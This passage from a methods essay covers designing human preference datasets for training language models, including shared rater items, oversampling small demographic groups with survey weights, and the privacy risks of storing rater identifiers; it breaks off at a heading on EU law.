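The best-known crossed dataset in this field concerns safety. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States judge the same 350 conversations between a person and a chatbot, to make comparisons between demographic groups more reliable. In each conversation, the person had tried to provoke the chatbot into saying something undesirable. The raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. This left 104 ratings per conversation, compared with what they describe as the usual three to five.

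When raters all see the same conversations, a difference between two groups can't be due to the conversations they saw. An analyst can also repeatedly draw five raters at random to see how much a conventional dataset's conclusions would depend on which raters it included.

Crossing raters with prompts keeps differences between people from being confused with differences between prompts, but the analyst still has to decide what counts as agreement. On one measure, Latino and Latina raters agreed with each other significantly more than other racial groups did, but on two other measures, White raters agreed most.

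When every rater judges the same conversations, fewer conversations get rated. The 123 raters gave 43,050 ratings in total, enough to rate each of the roughly 8,000 conversations in the source collection about five times. As a compromise, the team had each rater judge only a subset of a companion dataset, which had 990 conversations and 173 raters in the United States and India. Each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings.

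DICES raters scored conversations for safety and didn't choose between responses, so the dataset can't show which of two condolences a person would prefer. It does suggest that crossing, where every rater judges every item, suits a small, carefully chosen set of items. General training data needs thousands of prompts, so it is more realistic to include a small crossed block in a larger collection.

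### Shared items have to divide people

An anchor item that offers two nearly identical secular condolences would reveal nothing about religious differences among raters, however many raters judged it. Exam designers have a similar rule. *A Note on the Choice of an Anchor Test in Equating* finds that questions of medium difficulty make the best anchors because scores on them correlate most closely with scores on the whole test. *Choice of Anchor Test in Equating* (Sinharay and Holland, 2006) likewise finds that an anchor with a narrower spread of difficulty than the full test seems to perform as well as a miniature copy of it.

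As with pooled comparisons, an even split on an item can mean that raters disagree or that nobody cares. An item nobody cares about is useless as an anchor, so an even split alone isn't enough reason to choose one. A pilot can expose such items, because people's choices on them won't predict their choices on others.

The responses an item offers determine whether it can divide people. Developers usually get these responses by asking a language model the same question several times. *Cultivating Pluralism*, the study that introduced Community Alignment, shows that this can produce little variety.

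#### What people chose and what models wrote

Zhang and colleagues used two scales from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family and deference to authority, to "secular-rational" values, such as reason and individual choice. The other runs from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasise personal autonomy. The researchers first ran an exploratory study with about 200 people in each country, who also wrote their own ideal replies, and found that these two scales best distinguished people's preferences.

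For the main survey, the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips or a funny wedding toast, and each participant saw 20. Participants chose among four replies to each prompt: one from each end of a scale, a balanced one, and the default answer from Meta's language model Llama-3.3-70B. Choosing a secular-rational or self-expression reply scored 1, a balanced reply 0.5, and a traditional or survival reply 0. A participant's position on a scale was the average of these scores.

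People's positions clustered around the middle in a single peak, but every combination of values had substantial support in every country. The five countries' distributions looked much alike. On these everyday prompts, the scales described differences within countries rather than between them, so a team that used country as its only known subgroup would have missed most of the variation.

The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced reply and judged which expressed a given value more. In English, almost all the models scored toward the secular-rational and self-expression ends of the two scales. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both scales as the lowest-scoring models.

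A participant got full marks for choosing a reply that the researchers had selected to be clearly secular, while a model could get full marks for an answer only slightly more secular than the balanced one. The 41% therefore isn't the share of people whom the models satisfy. The models' scores may exaggerate how extreme their answers were, but they do show that the models lean the same way.

#### Why ordinary sampling hides preferences

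Raters can only choose from the responses an anchor item shows them. Developers usually generate these responses independently, with some randomness in word choice controlled by a setting called temperature. When the researchers generated sets of four responses this way, only 15% of the sets included a traditional reply and 30% included a survival-oriented one, averaged across models. Raising the temperature did not reliably help, since it changes the wording but may not change the values expressed.

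The researchers got better results by simply asking a model to write all four responses at once and make them "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional reply rose to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented reply rose to 53%. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely.

In one example, a user writes, "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" Ordinary sampling from GPT-4o gave four versions of "Of course! What's on your mind?" With the new instruction, one reply defended slowing down and another suggested spending five minutes on the task. A rater who values discipline could express that preference only with the second set.

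In the running example, recognising 90% of minority raters with confidence took 13 comparisons that offered the religious contrast. If only 15% of sets contain a traditional reply, R-0417 would have to judge about 87 sets to see 13 such comparisons. If 60% do, about 22 sets would be enough.

#### Can training pick up what the raters want?

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether the choice of responses affects what a model can learn. They prepared three versions of the data from about 5,500 PRISM training prompts. The first used responses sampled in the ordinary way from one model, the second used responses from the 21 models that PRISM had used, and the third used responses from one model given the diverse-values instruction. For each of the four values, they labelled the responses as someone who wanted that value would, then tuned two Llama models on the labelled data.

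The table shows how often the larger model expressed the target value more strongly after tuning with DPO than before.

| Value | One model, ordinary sampling | 21 models, ordinary sampling | One model, diverse values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |

A result of 50% means that tuning had no effect. Using 21 models barely helped, presumably because they all lean the same way.

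The researchers say fine-tuning raised results from close to chance to around 70–90%. That fits three of the values, but for secular-rational values the results with diverse responses ranged from 55% to 70% across methods and models. They also call the improvement universal, but there was one exception. When they showed the smaller model ten examples of survival-oriented choices instead of tuning it, it did worse with diverse responses (43%) than with PRISM's original ones (49%).

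GPT-4o, rather than human raters, chose the preferred responses in these experiments and judged the tuned models. In a check of 120 comparisons, it agreed with the researchers' own labels 86% of the time on the traditional scale and 78% on the survival scale. The researchers argue, I think rightly, that its errors don't undermine the result, because they were testing whether a model could learn GPT-4o's preferences, whatever those were. When the responses in a set were equally traditional, the procedure picked one arbitrarily, so ordinary sampling produced many labels that contained no preference to learn.

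However, the labels in each dataset came from a judge with one fixed preference. The experiment shows that a poor choice of responses can hide a preference that every rater holds, but not that better responses would make it possible to find a 10% minority among real raters.

### The Community Alignment dataset

The researchers used their sampling method to collect Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The researchers told raters to rely on their own opinions and ignore what the company might value, nearly the opposite of what OpenAI told its InstructGPT labellers. For 44% of comparisons, raters also explained their choice in writing.

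The layout combines shared and individual items. Raters began with prompts the researchers prepared and later wrote their own. In the first turn of each conversation, they chose among three deliberately diverse responses and a default one. They then wrote a follow-up and chose again, for two to four turns in total. At least ten people judged the same responses for each of 2,582 prompts, giving at least 25,820 comparisons, or 11% of the dataset.

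This is still far from an anchor block that everyone judges. If each of the 2,582 shared prompts had exactly ten raters, each would connect 45 pairs of raters, for a total of at most about 116,000 of the nearly 6.5 million possible pairs among 3,603 raters. Some prompts had more than ten raters, so the true number may be higher, but most pairs probably have no item in common. Comparing two such raters means going through other raters, as in the ring, or relying on a model of the text.

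#### Was it the first with overlap?

*Diverging Preferences* had already analysed two preference datasets in which several raters judged the same prompt, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, before Community Alignment appeared. Zhang and colleagues' claim that Community Alignment is the first such dataset is therefore too broad, even with their exception for DICES, which they set aside because it covers only safety.

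| Dataset | Raters per shared item | Number of shared items |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 4 | 10,461 |
| HelpSteer2 | 3 to 5 | about 12,000 |
| Community Alignment | at least 10 | 2,582 |

MultiPref is a serious alternative to Community Alignment for finding subgroups. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), each item is judged by two raters with a graduate degree in the relevant subject and two crowdworkers, drawn from a pool of 227 people. Each person made 184 judgements on average, well above Community Alignment's median of 67. *ResponseRank* also avoids drawing training samples that leave a rater with only one or two comparisons, which implies that the MultiPref files identify the raters.

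Community Alignment differs from MultiPref mainly in having more raters per item. With four raters per item, 66% of items would have no rater from a 10% minority, compared with 35% with ten raters. Community Alignment also deliberately offers responses that contrast in values, while answers to MultiPref's prompts may differ mainly in quality.

Overlap between raters is useful only if later processing preserves it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes collecting three to five judgements per item and keeping the three that agree most. If five raters chose between two responses, at least three would always agree, so this rule would make every item look unanimous. HelpSteer3 records how strongly raters prefer a response, so some disagreement remains, but the rule still discards the judgements that differ most from the rest.

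Researchers who use these datasets can lose the same information. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) reduces the votes on each MultiPref and HelpSteer2 item to a single share and discards tied items. That may suit its goal of training a better reward model, but an even split could be the clearest sign of two groups of raters.

### Items chosen to divide people can exaggerate division

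A team that searches for divisive items will find apparent examples even if the groups don't differ. Suppose 25 religious and 25 non-religious raters judge 200 items in a pilot, and the two groups have identical tastes. By chance, the ten items with the largest gaps would show differences averaging about 33 percentage points. Publishing those gaps would mean reporting noise, because they would average zero if the team tested the same items on new raters.

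Divisive items may also be rare in practice, a problem that new raters don't solve. Suppose the two groups in the running example differ only on condolences and similar prompts, which make up 5% of what users ask. On everything else, both groups pick the more popular response 80% of the time.

| | Two raters from the same group disagree | Two raters from different groups disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Items chosen to divide | 32% | 68% |
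| Items drawn at random | 32% | 34% |

People's group membership would hardly matter for most of what they ask a chatbot, but an analyst who saw only the chosen items might conclude that the population is polarised.

Zhang and colleagues' survey has a version of this problem. For each prompt, the researchers looked for replies that were clearly distinct and seemed equally plausible. Participants could also pick Llama's default answer, which they did from 35% of the time in India to 61% in the United States. The main analysis reasonably excludes those choices, because the default usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values and would have given that side two options. When the researchers put the default choices back in, scores shifted towards self-expression but still varied widely. But the headline chart for the United States uses only a minority of Americans' choices,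 and many of the excluded choices may have come from people who were happy with an ordinary answer.

The remedy is to add anchor items with prompts drawn at random from those users actually send and responses generated in the ordinary way. The same raters judge these and the items chosen for their divisiveness. The team uses the divisive items to infer which group a rater probably belongs to, and the random items to measure how much the groups differ in everyday use. Keeping the two sets separate also avoids measuring the groups on the same answers that defined them.

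Random anchors are poor at finding groups. If 5% of prompts divide people, a random block of ten will contain no divisive prompt about 60% of the time. Random anchors can also understate division, because ordinary sampling seldom produces a traditional reply, so people who want one can't show it. Unlike random anchors, which measure disagreement about what the model says now, chosen anchors measure how much people would disagree about things it could say.

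Each random item can go to only some of the raters. For example, a team with 1,000 raters could give all of them the same ten chosen anchors, plus ten random items each from a pool of 200. Each random item would then have about 50 raters, including about five from a 10% minority. Five raters are too few to learn much about the minority's preferences on any single item, but the minority would give about 1,000 answers across the pool, enough to estimate reasonably well how often its preferences differ from everyone else's.

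## How should small groups be oversampled?

Spreading random anchor items over 1,000 raters left a 10% minority with about five raters per item. A smaller group would have even fewer. Suppose 4% of people choose the religious condolence 80% of the time, while the other 96% choose the secular one 80% of the time. If 500 raters are recruited in proportion to the population, about 20 will belong to the small group. A pool of 40 raters, the size OpenAI used for InstructGPT, would have a 20% chance of including no one from that group.

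A representative sample of 1,000 Americans contains too few Muslims or Korean Americans for reliable estimates, according to Pew Research Center's *When surveying small populations, some approaches are more inclusive than others*. Pollsters usually address this by oversampling these groups.

### What the extra raters buy

If each of the 20 members judges one anchor item, the team's estimate of how often the group picks the secular reply has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. With a true rate of 20%, a typical 95% interval would run from about 3% to 38%. If the 500 raters include 100 members instead, the standard error falls to 4 points, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of members.

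Twenty members would still be enough to show that this group differs from everyone else, because its tastes are so unusual. Smaller differences are harder to detect. If both groups chose the secular reply about half the time, comparing 20 members with 480 other raters would reliably detect only gaps of about 32 percentage points or more. With 100 members and 400 others, the comparison would detect gaps of about 16 points or more.

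Those figures assume that the analyst knows who belongs to the group. Without labels, the analyst can use the two-comparison test, which checks whether raters agree with themselves more than with each other. The test needs about 1,240 raters when the group makes up 4% of the sample, but only about 110 when it makes up 20%. The covariance the test detects is proportional to the group's share multiplied by everyone else's share, which is 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.038 at 4% and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 at 20%. The number of raters needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of that product.

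### What the weights cost

If a small group makes up 4% of the population but 20% of the sample, the sample no longer resembles the population. Pollsters correct this by weighting, as Pew Research Center's *Oversampling is used to study small groups, not bias poll results* explains. Each rater's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Members of the small group get 4/20 = 0.2, and everyone else gets 96/80 = 1.2.

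Uneven weights make population-wide estimates less precise. The survey statistician Leslie Kish's formula gives the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted raters that would give the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{(400 \times 1.2 + 100 \times 0.2)^2}{400 \times 1.2^2 + 100 \times 0.2^2} = \frac{500^2}{580} \approx 431$$

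The team pays for 500 raters but gets the precision of 431 when it estimates what the whole population wants. This assumes that answers vary about equally in both groups, as they do in the running example.

Omitting the weights would do more harm than the drawbacks of using them. In the population, the secular reply wins 77.6% of the time, which is a lead of 1.24 points in a Bradley–Terry model. In the oversampled data it wins only 68% of the time, so a reward model trained without weights would give it a lead of 0.75 points. To avoid this, the developer can multiply each rater's terms in the training loss by that rater's weight. The unweighted data would also make persistent disagreement look about four times as large as it is.

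### Equal or proportional shares

How heavily to oversample a small group depends on what the team wants to estimate. Kalton and Anderson (1986), who reviewed ways of sampling rare populations, give the example of people with hearing defects. One survey might estimate the proportion of them who have hearing aids, and another the cost of treating hearing defects per head of the whole population. The first estimate requires sampling as many people with hearing defects as possible, while the second also requires measuring how common they are.

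Proportional recruitment is best for estimating an overall average if raters in every group cost the same and vary equally in their answers. Equal numbers are best for comparing two groups, because the error in the difference depends on 1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂, and the smaller sample contributes more to that sum. Equal numbers also suit developers who want to train a separate reward model for each group. The table shows the trade-off for the 4% group in a sample of 500.

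| Group's share of sample | Members | Standard error of group's rate | Effective sample size for population | Raters needed for two-comparison test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (proportional) | 20 | 8.9 points | 500 | 1,240 |
| 10% | 50 | 5.7 points | 481 | 275 |
| 20% | 100 | 4.0 points | 431 | 110 |
| 50% (equal) | 250 | 2.5 points | 271 | 60 |

Raising a small group's share of the sample from 4% to 20% more than halves the standard error for the group and reduces the effective sample by only 14%. Raising it further to 50% removes more than a third of the remaining effective sample. Surveys that must describe both several groups and the whole population usually need an intermediate level of oversampling, and *Methods for oversampling rare subpopulations in social surveys* (2009) identifies the extent of oversampling as the main issue when researchers can tell in advance who belongs to each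 group. One compromise is to make each group's sample proportional to the square root of its population share, which would give the small group here 17% of the sample.

Zhang and colleagues used a nationally representative sample for their five-country survey, which described what people prefer. For Community Alignment, the dataset meant for training models, they instead balanced the raters on age, gender and ethnicity.

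The table leaves out the cost of finding people, and Pew warns that oversampling small groups can be difficult and expensive. Smith (2019), in *Booster samples of marginal groups vs separate focussed studies*, notes that even surveys large enough for many subgroup analyses contain too few people from very specialised groups. A developer could add a booster sample of the group to the main sample or run a separate study of the group. A separate study would need to use the same anchor items so that the team could compare its results with everyone else's.

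### What recent datasets did

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) combined proportional and balanced recruitment for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 participants through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. In the United Kingdom and the United States, they matched samples to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Prolific needed at least 300 people to guarantee a representative sample, so the researchers set that as the minimum for each country. In a sample of 300, a group making up 4% of the population would supply about 12 people. The final samples still differed somewhat from recent census figures, and the researchers partly corrected these differences.

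PRISM recruited participants through Prolific, whose workers were concentrated in Europe and North America. It therefore ran 33 country-specific studies with quotas that gave each world region a similar number of participants, and balanced men and women where it could. The participants were born in 75 countries, but they all speak English and are still disproportionately White, Western and educated.

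Kirk and colleagues also tested how a panel's makeup affects how well its choices suit other people. They repeatedly drew a panel from their US sample, let it select the language model it rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited other participants. Panels of 100 White people appeared to serve the overall population better than representative panels of the same size, so an audit that checked only the average would have favored them, even though they left non-White participants worse off.

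#### DIVE fills every cell

Google researchers went further towards equal numbers in DIVE, a dataset of opinions on whether AI-generated images are harmful (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025, *Whose View of Safety?*). They crossed two genders, three age bands and five ethnic groups to make 30 cells, such as Black women aged 18–27, and recruited 23 to 25 people for each. After removing raters who failed attention checks, they based their main results on 637 people. Dividing the 104 raters in DICES into the same 30 cells would give an average of fewer than four per cell.

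Each DIVE rater judged about 50 of the 1,000 images, and each image received 20 to 30 ratings, so a typical cell supplied about one rating per image. That is enough to describe how a cell, such as young Black women, tends to rate images overall, but not how it rates a particular image.

The differences between broad groups were real but small. When raters scored how harmful they personally found an image, a randomly chosen woman gave a higher score than a randomly chosen man with probability 0.55, where 0.5 means no difference. The corresponding probability was 0.57 for Black and White raters and 0.503 for the youngest and oldest raters. The gaps narrowed when raters judged how harmful other people would find the image.

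Crossing traits such as race and age revealed differences within the broad groups. Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with outsiders, so a ratio above 1 indicates a shared outlook. The ratio was 1.12 for Black raters overall, but about 1.4 for those aged 18–27, 1.3 for those aged 28–43, and only 1.06 for those aged 44 and over. It was 0.83 for East Asian and Latinx raters in the oldest band, meaning they agreed with outsiders more than with each other. The researchers conclude that crossed groups are more cohesive than broad ones. However, the two younger groups of Black raters were the only crossed groups whose ratios remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

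#### HUMAINE recruits along one trait at a time

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, describe HUMAINE, a much larger project by Prolific itself. It asked 23,404 people in the US and UK to talk to two anonymous language models at once and say which was better. The project aimed for similar numbers in 22 groups, each defined by country and one other trait (age, ethnicity or politics). Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons.

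The analysis gives every language model an overall score and adds adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. It shrinks uncertain adjustments towards zero, so a few odd answers from a small group don't move the ranking much. It then averages the adjustments, weighted by census shares, to produce a ranking for the population, much as weights of 0.2 and 1.2 restored the population's proportions in the 4% example.

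Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank among the 28 tested differed by an average of 2.8 places between an age group and the population, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18–34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. Some of these differences may be noise, since many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. Participants also chose their own topics, so older people may have ranked the models differently because they asked about different things.

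HUMAINE's analysis adds a separate adjustment for each trait, so it assumes that being young shifts preferences by the same amount in every ethnic group. It would miss a preference held mainly by young Black raters, which DIVE's cells can reveal because they combine traits. But combining HUMAINE's traits would have produced far more groups to fill, and small cells also make individual raters easier to identify.

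Balancing recruitment on several traits separately doesn't balance the final data on any of them. People recruited for their age or politics, for example, presumably belong mostly to the largest ethnic group. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) analysed HUMAINE votes on 15 models and counted 14,266 from the largest ethnic group and 1,392 from the smallest.

HUMAINE is poorly suited to finding latent groups because it has barely more than one conversation per participant. Its 119,890 judgements come from asking participants five questions about each pair of models they compared.

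### How much do recorded traits explain?

Recruiting by age or ethnicity helps only if those traits predict what people want. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, examined ten datasets in which people judged the toxicity, politeness or similar qualities of texts. The raters' recorded traits explained 0.5% to 10.6% of the variation in their answers. In a US election survey, recorded traits and attitudes explained 72% of the variation in how people voted for president.

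More recent results are similar. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of raters' disagreement about the same item each demographic trait explained. No trait explained more than 6.2% in any of three datasets, and in DICES the maximum was 1.7%. Two raters from the same demographic group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups.

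A low percentage of explained variation is weaker evidence against distinct groups than it looks. Knowing exactly who belonged to the 4% group with reversed tastes would explain only 8% of the variation in single answers, because nearly everyone is in the other group and each person's answers vary anyway. The gap in agreement is more informative, since it would be 36 points in that example. A gap of only 3 points suggests that ordinary demographic traits don't mark out groups nearly as distinct as these, although an average over several ethnic groups could still hide an unusual one.

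Traits are more useful for predicting groups than individuals. Wang and colleagues asked language models to predict raters' judgements with and without the raters' demographic profiles. With the profiles, accuracy for individuals barely changed (from 58.7% to at most 58.9%), but the squared error in predicting a group's average judgement of an item fell by about an eighth. Much of one person's answer is idiosyncratic, and averaging over *n* people divides the variance from that source by *n*.

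Asking raters more about themselves can help a great deal in explaining why their ratings differ. *iNews* (2025) studied how strongly news posts affected people emotionally. The posts alone explained 13.1% of the variation in ratings, and adding extensive facts about each person raised this to 28.6%. A model that distinguished between individuals without using those facts reached 31.7%, so the facts captured most of the stable differences between people. The result may not carry over to comparisons of chatbot responses, but it suggests that a team should ask raters about more than their age, gender and ethnicity. PRISM, for example, also had participants describe their values in their own words.

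The same trait can matter in one task and hardly at all in another. In DIVE, women rated images as more harmful than men did. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), 262 people rated the offensiveness of online comments, and women's and men's scores differed by 0.02 points, which was not statistically significant. A pilot on the team's own items is therefore a better guide to which groups to oversample than results from another task.

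### When a few people stand for a group

Critics of demographic recruitment object that it makes a handful of people speak for everyone who shares a trait with them. Part of this objection concerns sample size. Suppose a team recruits only five members of the 4% group among 500 raters and gives each a weight of 4. The group then has the correct share of the total, but each person determines a fifth of its apparent preferences. Oversampling the group to 100 raters is much safer because it reduces the weight of each person.

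Collecting more answers from the same few people doesn't solve the problem either. If *n* raters each give *m* answers, and two answers from one rater have a correlation of ρ within the group, the answers are worth about

$$\frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a modest ρ of 0.1, 20 raters who give 50 answers each supply the equivalent of 169 independent answers, while 100 raters who give ten each supply 526. However many questions the team asks, 20 raters can never be worth more than 200.

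Errors in the recorded trait distort small groups more than large ones. If a group makes up 4% of raters and 2% of the majority are recorded in it by mistake, about a third of its recorded members don't belong there. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) reports that some raters in a large toxicity dataset gave conflicting information about themselves, such as two age groups. The researchers kept each person's most frequent answer because they couldn't tell mistakes from real changes.

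The rest of the objection would remain even with perfect records and thousands of recruits. The ecological fallacy in that paper's title means inferring an individual's views from the average of their group. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) shows how language models can do this. Giving seven models people's demographic profiles brought five models' answers closer to the group averages. In statistical tests, these gains came from answers clustering around the averages rather than from a better fit with individuals, so a model could match a group's average well and still be wrong about every person in it.

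This is a good reason not to treat a new user's ethnicity as evidence of what that user wants. It is a weaker objection to oversampling, because only a large sample of a group can show how much its members disagree with each other. Xu and colleagues recommend defining the target population first, then recruiting to quotas through several channels and recording raters' traits so that analysts can reweight the data later. But quotas can't reach a group that no recorded trait identifies, and the weak predictions above suggest that such groups may account for much of the disagreement.

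### Recruiting a group that has no label

Survey researchers have several methods for finding people who aren't identified on any list, and two of these methods suit preference data. One is to recruit through a trait that is more common in the group, and the other is to screen a large sample before deciding whom to study.

#### Recruiting through a related trait

Suppose that 4% of people lean towards religious condolences. This group includes 16% of the people who attend a religious service every week, who are 10% of the population, and 2.7% of everyone else. If the team draws half of its sample from weekly attenders and half from everyone else, the group makes up 0.5 × 16% + 0.5 × 2.7%, or about 9%, of the sample. A sample of 500 raters then includes about 47 members of the group instead of 20, and the two-comparison test needs only about a quarter as many raters.

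However, this design works poorly for describing the group. About 40 of the 47 members attend weekly and carry a weight of 0.2, while the other seven carry a weight of 1.8. By Kish's formula, the 47 are equivalent to only about 17 equally weighted members, fewer than the 20 that proportional recruitment would have supplied. Drawing about 21% of the sample from weekly attenders would work best, but it would raise the effective number only to 23.

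Leaving out the weights would bias the result. Only 40% of the small group attends weekly. If those members choose the religious reply 90% of the time and the rest choose it 73% of the time, the group's true average is 80%, but an unweighted average over the 47 recruits would be 88% because weekly attenders are overrepresented among them. Recruiting by a related trait is therefore a good way to discover that a group exists, but it doesn't reliably show what a typical member wants.

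#### Screening, then inviting people back

In a two-stage design, the team first gives a large sample of people a few anchor items, then uses their answers to decide whom to invite back. Suppose 2,000 people each judge three condolences. The table shows two possible rules for passing this screen.

| Religious choices required | People who pass | Members of the small group among them |
|---|---|---|
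| At least two out of three | 271 | 72 (26%) |
| Three out of three | 56 | 41 (73%) |

The stricter rule gives a purer group but misses nearly half of the 80 members. Under the looser rule, the team could invite back all 271 people who passed and a random 229 of those who didn't. If everyone accepted, the second stage would have 500 raters. About 73 of them would be from the small group, more than three times as many as proportional recruitment would supply. Including the random 229 lets the analyst weight the results back to the full 2,000 and learn something about members who failed the screen.

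The screen requires 6,000 comparisons, which the team can also use as ordinary data. If the team doesn't know how common the group is, it can start with a smaller batch. *Sampling Rare Populations*, on Dominic Ricottone's wiki, describes this as sequential sampling. The first batch gives researchers a better estimate of the group's size, which they use to plan the second.

Screening introduces bias because, here too, the answers used to sort raters overstate their preferences. Everyone who passed the strict rule picked the religious reply on every screening item, but the same people would pick it only about 64% of the time on new items.

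Raters also choose whether to come back. If 40% of the small group accepted the second invitation, compared with 80% of other people, members would make up 15% of the returning raters who passed the looser screen, instead of 26%. Weights based on the screening answers couldn't correct this, because members and non-members with the same answers would get the same weight. Raters who learn that certain answers lead to more paid work may also start giving those answers.

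Both methods require the team to suspect in advance what the group cares about. For example, ratings of three condolences won't identify people who prefer blunt advice. A team with no hypothesis has to start with a broad sample and varied anchor items, then look for persistent disagreement before deciding whom to oversample. It must also have kept rater identifiers that it can still use to invite the right people back.

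## What do stored rater identifiers cost in privacy, and how can the risk be reduced?

To invite members of a small group back for more comparisons, a team needs a code that links each rater's choices, and it needs a way to contact the person behind the code. It can store the codes, the contact details and the raters' self-reported traits separately. A file's privacy risks depend heavily on which of these it contains.

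| What the team stores | What it is needed for | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Random code, such as R-0417 | Measuring persistent disagreement and finding latent subgroups | It builds up a long record of one person's choices |
| Recorded traits | Finding, oversampling and weighting known subgroups | A combination of traits may fit only one rater |
| Platform account number | Paying raters and inviting them back | It may lead straight to a name |

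To find latent subgroups, an analyst needs only the random code, which shows that the same person gave all seven answers. The analyst doesn't need to know that person's age, country or account number.

Teams can end up storing a rater's account ID because it arrives with the data. Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, gives every worker a Worker ID. According to Iowa State University's *MTurk guidance*, the platform automatically attaches this ID to answers in surveys that researchers build on the site. The ID also links the worker's account to their other Amazon accounts and services, including shopping, lists and reviews.

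In *Mechanical Turk is Not Anonymous* (2013), Matt Lease and colleagues showed that the platform's design could expose personal information about many workers. Many people had assumed that workers and the researchers who hired them were anonymous to each other. The blogger psadil describes one of the paper's demonstrations in *Anonymizing MTurk WorkerIDs*: a web search for a Worker ID brought up the worker's photograph and full name. Not every worker was exposed, since a search for psadil's own ID found nothing.

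Scrambling the ID with a standard hash function gives little protection. The function always turns the same ID into the same string, so anyone with a list of Worker IDs can scramble them all and look for matches. Mechanical Turk claimed 500,000 workers in 2013, according to UT Austin's *Amazon's Online Workforce Not So Anonymous After All* (2013), and a computer could check that many in seconds. A randomly drawn code avoids this problem because it is not computed from the ID.

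### Identifying someone without a name

The draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, issued for consultation in July 2026 by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, propose three tests of whether data are anonymous. No record should contain a unique combination of values, nobody should be able to link a record to other information about the same person, and nobody should be able to infer anything meaningful about a particular individual. Data are anonymous if they pass all three tests and need further analysis if they fail any.

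A combination of traits can easily single out a rater. Suppose 1,500 raters, as many as PRISM recruited, report their gender (2 options), age band (5), ethnicity (5), religion (4) and region (10). That makes 2,000 possible combinations. If all were equally likely, about 700 raters would have a combination that nobody else in the file shared.

Some real combinations are much more common than others, which shifts the risk towards small groups. A rater whose combination covers 1% of the population would share it with about 15 others in the file, while one whose combination covers 0.01% would have an 86% chance of being the only person in the file with it.

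The danger comes mainly from people who already know that someone was a rater, such as a colleague or relative. They could find the record that matches the person's traits and read every choice the person made. In a pool of 40 contractors, knowing that someone is Brazilian might be enough to find the record. A stranger would have a harder time identifying a rater, even one whose combination of traits is unique in the file. If 0.01% of a country's 50 million adults share that combination, 5,000 people fit the record, and the file doesn't show which of them took part.

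Oversampling a small group has mixed effects on privacy. Recruiting 100 members instead of 20 makes each recruit harder to pick out, but it also makes any given member of the group more likely to be in the file.

#### Choices and items

A rater's linked choices can make their record unique even if it contains no traits. The more values a record contains, the more likely it is to be unique, and finding subgroups requires many linked choices.

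The list of items a rater judged can reveal even more than the rater's choices. Suppose that exactly ten people judged each of Community Alignment's 2,582 shared prompts, and the team assigned the prompts at random. Someone who knew two of the prompts a person had judged could identify that person's record about 98% of the time, because the other nine raters of the first prompt are very unlikely to have judged the second. A rater could reveal this by complaining online about two odd prompts. Anchor items that everyone judges are much safer. Learning that a rater picked the secular reply on one of them would still leave about 740 of 1,000 raters as candidates.

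In the best-known precedent, Netflix published the film ratings of about 500,000 subscribers for a competition, with codes in place of names. In 2008, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that eight ratings with approximate dates could single out 99% of these subscribers, even if two of the ratings were wrong. They also matched some records to public ratings on the film website IMDb, which exposed other films those people had rated and hinted at their political views. The EDPB cites this work when it warns that errors in a dataset may not prevent such matching.

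Preference data are harder to match in this way. Netflix subscribers had rated the same films elsewhere, but R-0417's choice between two condolence messages probably appears in no other dataset. The EDPB suggests that opinion survey answers may pass its linkage test for this reason, provided they don't include demographic details that could identify a person.

If R-0417 judged the same anchor items for another company, the new answers might not help anyone find the old ones. In the running example, all members of a group choose with the same probabilities, so someone could use the new answers to infer R-0417's group but not to tell R-0417 apart from its other members. Real raters in the same group differ more from one another, so their answers may be easier to match.

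#### Free text

Written answers are a more serious risk. If a rater writes "My mother died on Sunday" about their own mother, someone could compare the date of death with death notices in the rater's country. Both PRISM and Community Alignment include free text from raters.

Annotators may also explain their labels in similar ways from one item to the next. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) describes models that learn these individual habits. The researchers warn that repeated behaviour may reflect sensitive demographic, cultural or ideological patterns, and that nobody should use such models to infer private attributes. They did not test whether acquaintances could recognise an annotator's explanations, because the test would raise much greater consent and privacy concerns.

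The EDPB expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of re-identifying people, including gathering scattered public information about them.

### The legal position in the EU

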